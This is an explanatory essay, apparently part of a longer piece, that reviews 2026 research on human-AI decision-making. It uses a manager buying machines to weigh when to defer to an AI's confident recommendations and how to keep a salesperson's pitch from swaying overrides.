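In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied which cases an AI should leave to people and what it should show them. Americans recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the right answer each time. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

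In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment helped. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate following the AI. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements for human review, which they tested on new participants. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

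| Who decided | What people saw from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Its probability for each statement | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No probability for individual statements | 74.7% |
| Always people | One of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| Always people | Its probability for each statement | 72.3% |
| Always people | No probability for individual statements | 68.9% |

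When people decided every case, the AI's advice helped them a lot, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no clear difference.

The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own information. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their distrust of the AI. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so experienced buyers and amateurs may need different kinds of help.

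Human review can add less when the AI is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right 86.4% of the time with web search. Agarwal and colleagues predict 83.0% accuracy if people made every decision with its advice, and 86.7% if they decided only the 14% of statements where its confidence was lowest. These predictions assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

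Nobody in this experiment argued for an answer, but simple arithmetic suggests that the arrangement would also limit an advocate's influence. In the earlier example, the AI is right about 850 of 1,000 machines, and the manager overrules 40% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. Suppose the AI is confident about 700 machines and right about 665 of those, and unsure about the other 300 and right about 185 of those. Suppose also that a salesperson, who is equally persuasive whether or not he has a good case, adds 10 percentage points to both of the manager's override rates.

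| Machines she reviews | Accuracy without a pitch | Accuracy with the pitch |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| The 300 the AI is unsure about | 87.8% | 87.1% |

With the same habits, the manager is now more accurate than the AI alone, and the pitch lowers accuracy by less than one point instead of seven. This assumes that she overrules the AI at the same rates in both groups and that the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The firm should also record the AI's confidence before it reads anything from the seller, because after doctors had argued with GPT-4o, it was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

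The drawback is that the AI will sometimes give wrong advice with high confidence because its records are out of date, and nobody will look at those machines again. The firm therefore needs a way to reopen a case when a new fact turns up.

### Adding only what the AI doesn't know

People are not good at using facts the algorithm lacks without help. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to use the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

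Suppose the manager values two machines at 20,000 dollars each, the AI values both at 16,000, and she always settles halfway between the two values, at 18,000. She knows nothing about the first machine that the AI doesn't, so the best estimate is 16,000. For the second, she knows of an order, unknown to the AI, that adds 4,000 dollars to its value, so the best estimate is 20,000. Her figure is 2,000 too high for the first machine, where she should have relied on the AI more, and 2,000 too low for the second, where she should have relied on it less.

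In experiments where participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, their habit of averaging its predictions with their own raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced error by 25%. In a further experiment, encouraging people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked, instead of averaging, reduced error by 34%.

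It may be wise to list only the facts. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, describes research suggesting that people who can see how an algorithm works may be more inclined to second-guess it.

The second remedy, starting from the AI's figure and changing it only for specific facts, might also protect the manager from a salesperson who persuades her without giving any. If she instead settles halfway between her own estimate and the AI's, a salesperson who makes her feel that a machine is worth 4,000 dollars more raises her final figure by 2,000. Under the second remedy, that feeling would not change her figure, although a false fact still would. This is an inference, because the participants had no salesperson to deal with.

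#### Running the AI again

The firm could instead give the new fact to the AI and have it calculate a new figure. The manager then doesn't have to decide how much weight the fact deserves, and can see how much it changes the figure. If adding the order raises the AI's figure from 16,000 to 19,000 dollars, the order accounts for 3,000, and anyone who wants a higher figure has to give another reason.

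If an AI accepts only fixed types of data, a manager may have no way to enter a fact it lacks. She can then estimate how much that fact should change the forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people for this adjustment rather than for a complete forecast. In the paper's mathematical model, this gives more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error, and a complete forecast adds errors about matters the algorithm had already handled.

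Whoever gives the AI a fact from the salesperson should check it first and write it in their own words. If the firm forwards the salesperson's email instead, his arguments go straight to the AI, and false explanations led GPT-4o to abandon 31% of its correct answers in the clinical tests. The firm also has to look for facts that the salesperson leaves out, such as complaints from earlier buyers.

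Agarwal and colleagues left out systems in which people report their views to an AI, partly because people might exaggerate to get the result they want. They estimate that such reports would have added almost nothing in their experiment. But those reports were probabilities, and a specific fact about a machine could add far more.

### One person listens and another decides

A firm could have an engineer meet the salesperson and write down his claims and the results of checking them. The manager would decide from that record without meeting the salesperson. This would help keep the manager from being swayed by parts of the pitch that carry no information, such as the salesperson's charm, his confidence and the awkwardness of refusing him to his face.

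Warning the manager may not be enough. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which advice influenced people's guesses regardless of what they believed about its quality. A manager who thinks poorly of a pitch may therefore still be influenced by it.

Evidence also suggests that it helps to read the record before forming a view. Yaniv et al. (2012) compared people who could make their own estimate before seeing other people's opinions with "blindfolded" participants who couldn't. The blindfolded participants weighed the opinions more evenly and were more accurate, although they felt less confident. The independent tie-breakers who settled disagreements between a person and an AI may have had the same advantage, since they had no earlier answer to defend. But none of the opinions in these experiments came from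 someone on commission, and it would be a mistake to give a salesperson's opinion the same weight as everyone else's.

The arrangement could also make the manager discount good information. In experiments reported in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), people drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents and could also use a partner's draws. They gave the partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. A manager who reads that the engineer saw the repaired part working may give that report less weight than if she had seen the part working herself.

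A written record also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Most of the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm had relied mainly on written reports. An engineer who likes the salesperson can also pass the pitch on to the manager in a flattering summary. It would help to leave the engineer's own recommendation out of the record and to include claims that turned out to be false.

The firm pays for two people's time, and the manager can't ask the salesperson questions as she thinks of them. Providing a second opinion only when she requests it would cost less, but most participants in the film-review experiment who could request one never did.

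### Reasons and scores for overrides

A firm could also let the manager hear from the salesperson but require the manager to give a reason whenever she overrules the AI. A useful reason identifies a fact that the AI lacked and explains how she checked it. For example, she could write that three customers confirmed that repairs take under a day, but not just that the supplier is reliable. This requirement targets overrides that rest on a general impression, and it resembles the remedy that worked for Balakrishnan and colleagues. But they tested a way of making predictions. A form that the manager fills in after making up her mind may change nothing, and the salesperson could suggest what to write on it.

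The rule would also block some good overrides. An experienced buyer may correctly sense that something is wrong with a machine before she can explain why. The firm could allow a few unexplained overrides a year and see how they turn out.

Recording whether each override was right would show which people overrule the AI well. This seems worth knowing, because the bail judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But it takes many cases. When there are only two options, a manager's overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. If 60% of hers are right, the firm needs about 200 overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her record from chance, which would take ten years at 20 overrides a year.

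The firm also has to see what would have happened if the manager had followed the AI. On small purchases, it could follow the AI's recommendation in a random selection of the cases where she disagrees, as the retailer did with its buyers. Scoring her only on bad purchases would also make her more afraid of being blamed for overruling a "do not buy".

Individual claims are quicker to score than whole purchases. If a salesperson promises that an engineer will come within an hour, the manager can check that promise at the first breakdown. The firm could show the manager each salesperson's record before the next pitch. Feedback on accuracy reduced the influence of bad advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, although participants received that feedback within minutes.

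### What the manager's firm could do

| Arrangement | What it is meant to prevent | Tested with someone trying to persuade? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when it is confident | Changes to good recommendations | No | Missed machines when the AI's records are out of date |
| Enter checked facts and run the AI again | Giving facts the wrong weight | Partly: false explanations misled GPT-4o, but nobody had checked them first | Time spent checking, and an AI that can use the facts |
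| One person listens, another decides | Personal pressure | No | A second person's time, and lost detail |
| A checkable reason for each override | Overrides based on an impression | No | Paperwork, and some good hunches |
| Scores for overrides and claims | Trusting the wrong people | Partly: quick feedback weakened bad advisers | Years of records, and fear of blame |

For an ordinary purchase, the firm could run the AI before anyone speaks to a seller and accept its recommendation if its confidence is high. If its confidence is low, or if the salesperson submits a specific new fact in writing, an engineer would check the facts and rerun the AI, and the manager would decide from the record. The manager might meet the salesperson only for very large purchases, where the manager may need to negotiate or see the machine being sold.

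How much checking is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. If a check costs 300 dollars and prevents a mistake one time in ten, it saves money only when the mistake would cost more than 3,000 dollars. When a mistake would cost less, as with cheaper machines, the firm would do better to follow the AI and accept its occasional mistakes.

The arrangement might also change what sellers do. Salespeople who can't meet the manager have less reason to work on being likeable and more reason to bring test results. They may also put more effort into winning over the engineer, or decide that the firm is too much trouble and offer their best prices elsewhere. A firm that buys many machines could test the new process by using it for a random half of its purchases and the old one for the rest, then comparing the prices paid and the machines' performance.
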